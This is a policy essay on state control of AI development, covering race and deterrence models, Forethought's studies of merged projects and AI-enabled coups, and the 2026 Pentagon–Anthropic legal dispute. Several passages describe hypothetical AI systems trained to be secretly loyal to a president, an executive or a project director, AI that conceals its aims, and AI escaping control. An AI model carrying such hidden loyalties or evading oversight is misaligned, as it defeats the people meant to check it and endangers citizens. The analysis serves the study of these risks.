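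If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better when q is greater than 1/9, about 11%. That is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be enough even if they were far from perfect.

The result is sensitive to the payoffs. If the state that holds back alone suffers a disaster worth −50 instead of 0, q has to be above 51/59, or about 86%, which requires very good inspections. If winning the race alone is worth more than 10, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works only if the dangers are so great that even the winner would have preferred a mutual halt. A president who expected to control the AI and avoid war would prefer winning to a mutual halt.

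Another example shows how such a president might reason. Suppose the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will then build. But if the project also brings a 15% risk of catastrophic war, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. Building then carries a 23.5% risk of disaster, so holding back is safer.

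### Would rivals try to stop it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a Manhattan Project for superintelligence typically to end in extreme escalation. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a large AI lead threatens other states whether its owner keeps control of the AI or loses it. Rivals would therefore disable the leading project through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical strikes. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

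The threat of sabotage might at least slow everyone down. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that the standoff would become unstable if projects grew so secure that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, leaving only missiles. Barnett and Scher think the standoff needs projects that can keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. Aschenbrenner's plan would deliberately remove that vulnerability. His best argument for a government project is that it could shut out Chinese spies, but shutting them out would also leave China with fewer ways to stop the project short of war.

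Rendall and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. An attack would be more likely if foreign governments could see an intelligence explosion happening, or if there were a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

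Fearon himself has argued, according to Rendall and colleagues, that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack an American project, and the United States would gain less by building one. But a government that wrongly believed its weapons were in danger might still attack in a crisis.

### What defenders can reply

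**Private firms are already racing.** Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Competition between American labs also gives China a reason to try to catch up, whoever owns the labs. If an intelligence explosion frightens Beijing into attacking data centres, it will probably attack them whether they belong to OpenAI or the Pentagon. Anyone who objects that a government project would start a race should therefore count only the danger that state control adds.

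That addition could still be large. A foreign government fears a company's leading model because of what somebody might do with it, but it would see a project run by the national security state as a sign of what that state intends to do. Presumably this is why Belfield ranks the purely American project below private firms on peacefulness, though he admits that companies also race hard for customers and investors.

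A government can stop every AI developer in the country and sign a treaty with other governments, whereas a single firm that pauses loses customers to its competitors. Barnett and Scher concede that a centralised project could make a slowdown or halt easier, because officials would have fewer developers to coordinate. They add that if its leaders judged its strategy too dangerous, the project could switch to building the technology for enforcing a halt.

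This is a strong argument for subordination but a weaker one for a government project. A government needs to know what its firms are doing and be able to make them stop if it is to sign a treaty, but it can do both without owning or merging them. A merged project also gives officials, contractors and members of Congress a stake in its survival. The Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance and, in the judgment of Rendall and colleagues, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. A government with those priorities might use its control to speed up AI development.

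**A government could control an AGI project without keeping it secret.** The US government hid the original Manhattan Project from Congress and even from the vice president. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat that and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. Belfield goes further and would share redacted risk assessments and test results with adversaries. He points to the Cold War's "bomber gap" and "missile gap" as panics that secrecy helped to cause. An adversary could also more easily believe that a partnership of several countries was not planning a surprise attack, since its leaders would have to persuade the allies first.

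A project could guard its models closely while announcing when it would train them and how it would test them. But inspectors checking those announcements might learn other secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the arms control scholars Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control treaties are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a country's defences. Inspection works best when the military technology looks different from civilian technology and is not integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous and recognisable data centres.

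It was easier in 2024 to believe that inspectors could verify a treaty banning superintelligence projects. Commercial models now use so many of the world's AI chips that inspectors will find it hard to tell a forbidden project from an ordinary one if superintelligence comes from further improvements to those models. Treaties would be easier to verify if governments limited the size of all large training runs, including commercial ones, but developers would have to accept a limit on their main business.

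### Is there already a race with China?

Much of the case for a government project depends on the claim that China is already racing towards superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues find far from clear. China has not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the early nuclear age, and in public it does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have promoted the story of a race almost alone. Some may believe it, and technology companies also have a commercial interest in it.

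This evidence deserves some weight, although two of the three authors had already argued against racing in 2025. It mainly concerns public behaviour, so it could miss a secret programme, but a programme on the necessary scale would be hard to hide, for the same reasons that Katzke and Futerman give for an American one. An American project could create the rival it was meant to defeat if China is not yet racing, but holding back is riskier for the United States if China is racing in secret. Intelligence about Chinese data centres and chip purchases could help settle which is true, and collecting it would cost far less than merging the labs.

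The dispute also depends on how much military power superintelligence would bring. If the decisive capability in the timing argument's first premise means weapons strong enough to defeat the American military, the same technology would threaten China and Russia if the United States had it, so anyone who accepts the premise has to take their reaction seriously. Someone who fears only that a firm could hide from its regulators or outlast them in court can accept the premise and still doubt that any foreign power would go to war over the technology.

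The earlier formula can include the risk of a race. Let r be the amount by which state control raises the chance of a catastrophic race or war above the risk from private competition, and let W be the loss if one occurs. The harm of control then rises from C to C + rW. Suppose W is 100 and control does no other harm. Acting now is then worthwhile only if r is below 5% in the earlier example where enforcement power fell by about half, and below about 0.5% in the example where it barely fell.

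Nobody can estimate r that precisely, but it surely depends on what the government does. A rival would have little reason to be alarmed by reporting rules and inspectors, but strong reason to be alarmed by a merged project with a mandate to win. Starting that project early would also give the rival more time to build a competing one or prepare an attack.

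## The charge that one state-run project would give its rulers unchecked power

A government project could be as dangerous to the citizens of the country that builds it as to that country's rivals. Katzke and Futerman warned briefly that the project's leaders would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. The research group Forethought has made the case at length, comparing one merged project with several competing ones and studying how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state.

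### What a merger would change

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if all Western AGI development became one project. They call the paper a rough research note and are not very confident in their answer.

A merger would end the race between Western firms, but this would probably not help much. Regulation could restrain the race without a merger, and teams inside one project might still compete. Competition also does some good, because rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

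A single state-run project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen it, but extra bureaucracy could cancel the gain, and China might pool its own computing power or blockade Taiwan. Pausing a project justified by the need to beat China would also be hard.

The arguments about security are just as mixed. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew much larger than the separate firms combined, spies would have more employees and buildings to target. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep dangerous models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the means to steal them and would try harder.

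They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Rival developers have the skill to recognise misconduct in a competitor's work and a motive to expose it, and a merger would remove them. Without competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the president, who can pay more attention to one developer than to five. The law could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but this access would last only as long as the policy did, because the project wouldn't need sales to survive as a firm with rivals does.

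Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident a merger would be good. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no design that would stop a hugely powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

That guess depends on how they rate other dangers. They put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. If a merger cut that risk by a fifth, it would fall by at most two percentage points. Someone who put the risk at 50% would expect a ten-point drop, and might accept a considerable danger of dictatorship in exchange.

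A merger might also leave fewer chances for a fatal mistake. If each of three developers had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escaped control, the chance that at least one did so would be about 14%. But the developers use similar methods, so their mistakes would probably overlap, and a single project might take larger risks without competitors to criticise it.

Aschenbrenner thinks a government project is inevitable, so these comparisons would hardly matter if he is right. Hadshar and Davidson disagree. They argue that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government can also be heavily involved through contracts without merging the developers.

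### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain how the concentrated power could become absolute. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and each needed people to carry it out. Mature democracies rarely face coup attempts, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

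Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or less than 1%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real people do not decide independently, since plotters pick helpers they trust and one refusal can encourage others. Even so, a smaller plot is much easier to hide.

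Forethought also estimates how large the replacement workforce could be. By 2030 the biggest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ operations a second, while a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Even 1 million copies working around the clock would put in as many hours as about 4 million people on a 40-hour week, roughly twice the civilian workforce of the US government. (Replacing soldiers would also require robots and drones, which take longer to build.)

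Three conditions make a coup more likely:

- **Loyalty to one person.** Military and government AI might obey a single leader rather than the law. A head of state could ask for this openly, as the army's formal commander. Designers would also struggle to specify what the AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal.
- **Hidden loyalty.** An AI might appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, though only in crude ways that are easy to discover. An executive could tell an AI workforce to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could do the same to its successors until one of them ran military systems.
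- **Exclusive access.** A few people might keep the best systems for hacking, strategy or weapons design to themselves. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use to save time, and a president could demand it on grounds of national security.

These conditions reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plant loyalties that auditors with weaker AI would miss. A plotter would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units could not intervene.

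Forethought thinks a coup would most likely come from people who at first want much less power, and some of them may sincerely believe that they are preventing a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise counts the concentration of power among the harms that can arise without anyone intending them.

Forethought's report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking, and that can control robots. Such systems may never arrive, or may arrive slowly enough for armies to adopt safeguards. But AI has already reduced the number of people needed for some government work. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, says that 20 people using the Pentagon's video-analysis system, Project Maven, now do work that once took 2,000.

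*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the idea that AI would make an autocrat safer. A state can jail a disobedient official but not an AI agent, which has no fear or conscience to appeal to and so cannot be loyal in the human sense. A regime that automated its economy would also face many people angry at losing their jobs. A cautious ruler might therefore keep human subordinates, but a reckless one could still seize power and discover the problem afterwards. Forethought accepts that a coup could succeed at first and then fail when the AI turned out to have aims of its own. By then the ruler might have dismissed the people who could have helped stop the AI.

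### The same plot, from the White House and from a company

In a hypothetical 2030, one American developer has AI far better than anyone else's. The AI can do the work of most lawyers, programmers and officials, and the army has begun using it to fly drones and plan operations. One person wants to use the AI to escape a decision that would end his power.

Suppose first this person is a president who expects to lose the next election. He demands unrestricted access to the developer's best model, citing national security. Over the next two years, his administration replaces many officials with copies of the model that follow the president's instructions. The AI finds old statutes that justify investigating his opponents and identifies officers who might refuse an unlawful order, so that he can transfer them. After a cyberattack on the power grid, he declares an emergency and postpones the election,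 and drones guard the capital. He could cite some legal power for nearly every step before the last.

Suppose this person is the developer's chief executive, and a court is about to break up his company. He has already replaced most of his researchers with AI and told it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. The army buys that model after it passes every test. When the court rules against him, the drones stop obeying their officers and surround the capital. Any hint of the plan would have led to his arrest, so he had to hide it until then.

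| | President | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can give lawful orders to officials and soldiers, and can present unlawful ones as emergency measures | Has authority only inside the company |
| Armed force | Already commands the army | Must hack the army's AI, corrupt it before sale or build weapons in secret |
| Elections | Must win, rig or cancel one | Faces none, though a board may dismiss him |
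| Courts | Depend on the president's own officials to carry out their judgments | Can have him arrested |
| Rival firms | Could give Congress independent advice and the army a second supplier | Could find the hidden loyalty and help the government defend itself |

A president and a chief executive plotting to seize power would both need AI that obeys them rather than the law, and both would benefit if nobody else had comparable systems. The president would need much less from the AI, because the law already gives him soldiers, officials and a reason to demand secrecy. He could also stop halfway and keep much of what he had gained, while a chief executive whose plot failed would probably go to prison. But a president's term ends, and the public watches him far more closely than it watches an executive.

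Nationalizing an AI developer would not necessarily stop the person running it from seizing power. Forethought imagines a merged American project led by a Dr Nathan Reeves, who fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon. He makes the project's AI secretly loyal to himself, and outsiders cannot detect this because no other organization understands the systems as well. When the president moves toward war, Reeves has robots surround the White House. If a project director could do this, nationalization would have passed the danger from a company executive to a government official. This possibility lowers s0, the chance that early control succeeds, in the earlier formula.

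The two routes could also combine, with the state taking over an advantage that a company built. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an American company automates AI research in 2029, and its competitors, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The US government then merges all American AI development out of fear of China.

### Would constitutional checks hold?

Defenders of a government project reply that somebody will hold this power anyway, and that a constitutional state is safer than a company. Citizens can vote a president out, Congress can cut off his funding and impeach him, and soldiers swear to defend the constitution rather than the president. The public does not elect a company's chief executive. When Forethought published its coup report in April 2025, American developers were also not required to disclose what their internal models could do.

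Leaving the firms alone would not keep power dispersed either. Forethought cites an estimate that by early 2027 the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars, which only a few developers can afford. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading company could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing huge numbers of broad patents or shaping regulation in its own favour. In the extreme case, nearly all power could end up with one country, one company or one person. Forethought's coup report argues that the risk of a coup would be serious even with several equally capable firms, but significantly higher with only one.

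This is a good reply if the constitutional checks would still work once a president had such AI. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division, doubts that they would. He expects AI to expand presidential power even without AGI, and his first example is emergencies. The United States had more than 40 national emergencies in force when he spoke in October 2025. Courts have usually deferred to presidents in a crisis, and the damage has been limited because wars and panics end. But if hostile states can use AI to attack power grids and banks at any time, the danger may never clearly end. A president might start monitoring network traffic and financial transactions after a two-day attack, then keep monitoring in case of another.

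Secrecy could weaken the checks further. Rozenshtein uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI that is used in a classified programme and that its own designers cannot fully explain. Members of Congress depend on the executive branch for the information they need to oversee such a programme, and they may lack the expertise to understand it. The steel companies could challenge Truman at once because he seized the mills openly. But a judge might never hear about a classified instruction to an AI system, or might hear only after the system had acted.

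*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that officials may refuse to carry out a president's orders because they find an order wrong, because the law protects them from dismissal for refusing to act illegally, or because a later president might prosecute them. Officials also leak. For example, the public learned about the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Developers would build government AI to obey and to keep secrets, so officials might give it their most controversial work.

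Responding to Rozenshtein, DiNapoli (2026) singles out the claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional." If that is right, the reply about constitutional states is much weaker than it looks, because the constitution's checks would always have depended on thousands of people who took time to persuade and might refuse. AI would remove those people without any change in the law.

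The claim probably goes too far. Truman obeyed the Supreme Court and returned the mills, and Rozenshtein himself counts that case among the exceptions to judicial deference. A fixed election date also limits a president's power without anyone needing access to secrets, and the states, not the president, run American elections. Even so, a president could use AI to flood voters with tailored propaganda, and Rozenshtein argues that free speech law does not limit how much the government itself may say.

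Slow adoption of AI gives the checks on government power more time. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the government is famously slow and clumsy with new software and that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. They do not oppose the government's use of AI, and some of them think it should have a large role. But an emergency might make an agency adopt AI quickly.

Armies have their own reason to keep people in the chain of command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control of nuclear weapons with preventing a worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether military AI would leave room for human disobedience. It suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. A treaty requiring this would also protect citizens from their own government, because the soldiers who kept control of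 the weapons could refuse to join a coup.

Existing AI systems also give reason to doubt that democracy alone is enough protection. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares them across political regimes and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, including centralised data, merged civilian and military systems, and gaps in oversight, do not neatly match regime type. The systems need not be advanced or even accurate to help such rule. A democracy may still be less likely than a dictatorship to abuse them, since elections and courts may limit what officials do. But a government can build these systems for ordinary reasons, and a worse successor can then use them for repression.

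### Where the danger comes from

Critics of a government project tend to treat state control, merger and presidential command as a package, though a government could choose one without the others.

Not every form of state control would help someone seize power. An inspector who can stop a training run gives the president the power to block research, and nobody can stage a coup that way. A power to demand unrestricted use of the best model is far more dangerous. The distinction is not perfect, because a president could halt every developer except the one that obeyed him. But he would have to do it repeatedly, and the firms he was ruining would see it and could sue.

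A merger does more damage because it removes competing firms. With several developers of similar ability, a government can use one company's AI to monitor another's and buy military systems from more than one supplier. Forethought calls having only one project a single point of failure, since one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect the AI in every agency and military unit at once. It advises governments not to centralise unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

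Control by the executive alone is worse still. If only the president and a few appointees know what the project can do, Congress and the courts cannot tell when to intervene. A merged project that gave Congress and the courts full access would be safer, at least while the president felt bound to obey them.

A state could also share control of the project with other governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option, though Forethought says that most of the series is work in progress and that it does not plan to continue this line of research. In a podcast about the series, Forethought's Hadshar discusses a US-led coalition and the example of Intelsat, an organisation that several governments set up to run communications satellites. In such a coalition, an American president would have to deal with leaders he could not dismiss, but they could restrain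 him only if they held something he needed, such as chips or computing centres on their soil.

The opening illustration put C, the harm done by control, at 10 or more to allow for abuse by the state. That figure is too high because C should include only the danger that control adds. Some danger of a coup would exist anyway, since a president could buy powerful AI from private firms without controlling them.

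Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a president tries to seize power with the help of AI. Three checks each have a 50% chance of stopping him: independent developers, human officials and soldiers, and Congress and the courts. If the checks work independently, one attempt in eight succeeds, so the overall risk is 2.5%. A merger removes the independent developers and doubles the risk to 5%. If a seizure of power again counts as a loss of 100, this adds 2.5 to C. If the merger added little else to C, C would stay below the earlier limit of 5, which applied where waiting cut enforcement power by about half. It would exceed the limit of about 0.56, which applied where waiting barely reduced that power.

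The same merger does more harm once AI has replaced the officials and soldiers, because it then raises the risk from 5% to 10%. That adds 5 to C, which is the whole limit in the more favourable example. If the project also shuts out Congress and the courts, the risk reaches 20% and the merger adds 15 to C, more than any limit in the opening illustration. In practice, secrecy would weaken all the checks at once, so the danger could rise faster than in these figures. Reporting rules and inspectors would leave all three checks in place, so this danger would add almost nothing to C.

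The state could merge the developers early, while people still do most of the government's work, but a project created in 2027 could still exist when AI took over that work. The country would then face the higher risk without any independent developers. An early merger would avoid this only if the project ended before that point, and the officials in charge of it would have little reason to end it.

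## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026: who sets the terms of use

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the use of Anthropic's Claude for every lawful purpose, which is close to the unrestricted use that critics of state control fear most. Anthropic refused two of those purposes. The government could drop the company, and the Pentagon largely did, but it didn't get the terms it wanted.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

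American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

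In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

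Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

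At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day.

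Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two statutes. He relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Amodei. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, but they never reached one.

### What the Defense Production Act could have done

The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defense contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. It also lets him collect information about what industry can produce. Wilfully disobeying a supply order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

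In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden used only the power to collect information. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commerce Department then began to write standing rules for these reports, as The Cairo Review notes, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Hegseth was threatening to use the stronger power to compel supply. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the two clauses, Anthropic's engineers would have had nothing to build. Lin's order describes the military usage policy as purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. But if training had made Claude refuse some military tasks, the Pentagon would have needed a retrained model. The government would then have been ordering a company to make a product it had never sold. Such an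 order is harder to defend in court. It is also harder to enforce, because officials cannot easily tell whether reluctant researchers have done their best.

Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court has ruled on either kind of order. But his threat weakened the government's later case. Lin reasoned that invoking the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which did not fit a genuine fear that it was a saboteur. The inference is fair but not certain, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

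### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

Lin suspended the president's order, the contractor ban and the first designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that openly insisting on a contract term is neither sabotage nor subversion. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but dropped the claim after the company showed that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Its remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model, which it supported mainly by saying that it no longer trusted the company.

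Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. Michael had complained in a memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government acted one day after Amodei's public refusal. The same two restrictions had been in force for about two years, and no one in the government had called them a security risk. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply first. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors.

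Anthropic lost one of its claims, that the president had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products. It cited the Supreme Court's decision on Truman and the steel mills, but Lin ruled that the company had not shown that the president lacked this authority. A president has much more freedom to tell his own agencies what to buy than to take over a company's property.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that a supplier's motive for doing so is irrelevant under the law, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit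 Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users requested, as Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

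The majority also let the Pentagon stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system, and held that the Pentagon could act before hearing the company's objections. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law and, like them, should cover only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

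The National Law Review points out that, under the majority's definition, the Pentagon could now label almost any software company a risk, because such companies can change their products through updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

Both rulings can stand because the two statutes are worded differently. Katsas and his colleague had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute in her case, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they disagreed with her about why the Pentagon had acted. They blamed the contract dispute, noting that the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. Each explanation seems right about part of what happened. A buyer worried about refusals would remove Claude from its weapons systems but would have no reason to forbid contractors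 from using Claude for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit considered only the narrower exclusion.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but other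 agencies may use it.

### What exclusion cost, and what it bought

Anthropic kept both of its limits despite the pressure. It had already given up its other restrictions during ordinary negotiations, and in October it was still defending these two in court. A threat works best when the target can escape punishment by giving in. The Pentagon later undermined its own threat when its lawyers told Lin that the department feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing on 27 February.

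The company's losses are hard to calculate because Lin suspended the harshest measures within a month. Before she did, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

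Investors soon regained their confidence. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen from $380 billion in February to more than $900 billion. The company can evidently do without the Pentagon's direct business, since the $200 million agreement equaled about 0.05% of even the February valuation. The valuation is much weaker evidence that Anthropic could have survived a ban on dealings with every military contractor, including large technology companies. The government never enforced that ban for long enough to test its effect.

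The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply it within hours of the break. But replacing a model that other systems depend on takes time, which is why Trump and Hegseth allowed six months. Trade associations told Lin that contractors had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and faced having to rebuild products that contained Claude. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief declared the ban still in force after Lin's March order. The D.C. Circuit also declined in April to suspend the second designation, so Anthropic remained excluded where the Pentagon most wanted it to be.

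The government's break with Anthropic was not complete, even at the Pentagon. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected partners for defensive work. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began to deploy it, according to news reports that Lin cited. By June the agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump wrote that the government didn't want Anthropic's technology, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together.

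The Pentagon would probably have done better to settle the terms earlier. It signed the agreement in July 2025, when Anthropic's military terms already contained both limits, and demanded their removal a few months later. If it had insisted on permission for all lawful uses before signing and Anthropic had refused, the talks would have ended without a phase-out or a lawsuit. This supports writing firm purchasing rules before agencies come to depend on a model, which the state can do without controlling the developer.

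### Refusing a supplier and commanding one

A government needs only an alternative supplier to stop buying from a company, but to command the company it needs legal authority and a way to check that the company has obeyed. Lin emphasised this difference in March when she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. The February orders did contain one command, Hegseth's instruction that Anthropic keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Amodei had already offered to help with a transition, so nobody found out what would have happened if he had refused.

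The number of capable developers matters because the military can credibly threaten to drop one only if another has a good enough model. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best model is worth 100 a year to the military and the second-best 95, and that the best developer's restrictions reduce its model's value by 10. The military then gets 90 from the best model and 95 from the second-best, so it drops the best developer. If the second-best model is worth only 40, the military does better by accepting the restrictions, and its threat to leave is no longer believable.

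The military would then have to accept the restrictions or try to command the company. On these figures, a command is worth attempting only if the losses from litigation, departing staff and grudging service total less than 10. But the restrictions would also hinder the military more as it used the model for more of its work. The Cairo Review expects the state to take a harder line once a model becomes strategically indispensable, and lists military dependence among four developments that could push Washington towards direct control.

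A government in that position would still have the copies on its own machines, which Anthropic says it cannot switch off. It could break the contract and use them as it liked, except where training made the model refuse. But the copies would soon fall behind. If capability doubled every four months, as in the earlier example, a copy would trail the newest model by a factor of about 2.8 after six months and 8 after a year. To keep up, the state would need the company's continuing work, which is much harder to compel than a halt. An order to stop can work quickly, as when one took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

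Mythos gives a small preview of such dependence. When Anthropic had something the government badly wanted, officials negotiated with the company even though the Pentagon still called it a security risk. But the work did not involve autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, so it doesn't show what either side would do if a restriction barred the use of the only model able to stop an attack.

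The dispute provides little evidence about premise 2 of the timing argument, that a state's enforcement power falls as a developer pulls ahead. Anthropic turned down a contract term, which any supplier may do, and then went to court. It did not disobey a binding order. It also had close rivals, so the state could do without it.

### A private veto, or a punishment for refusing

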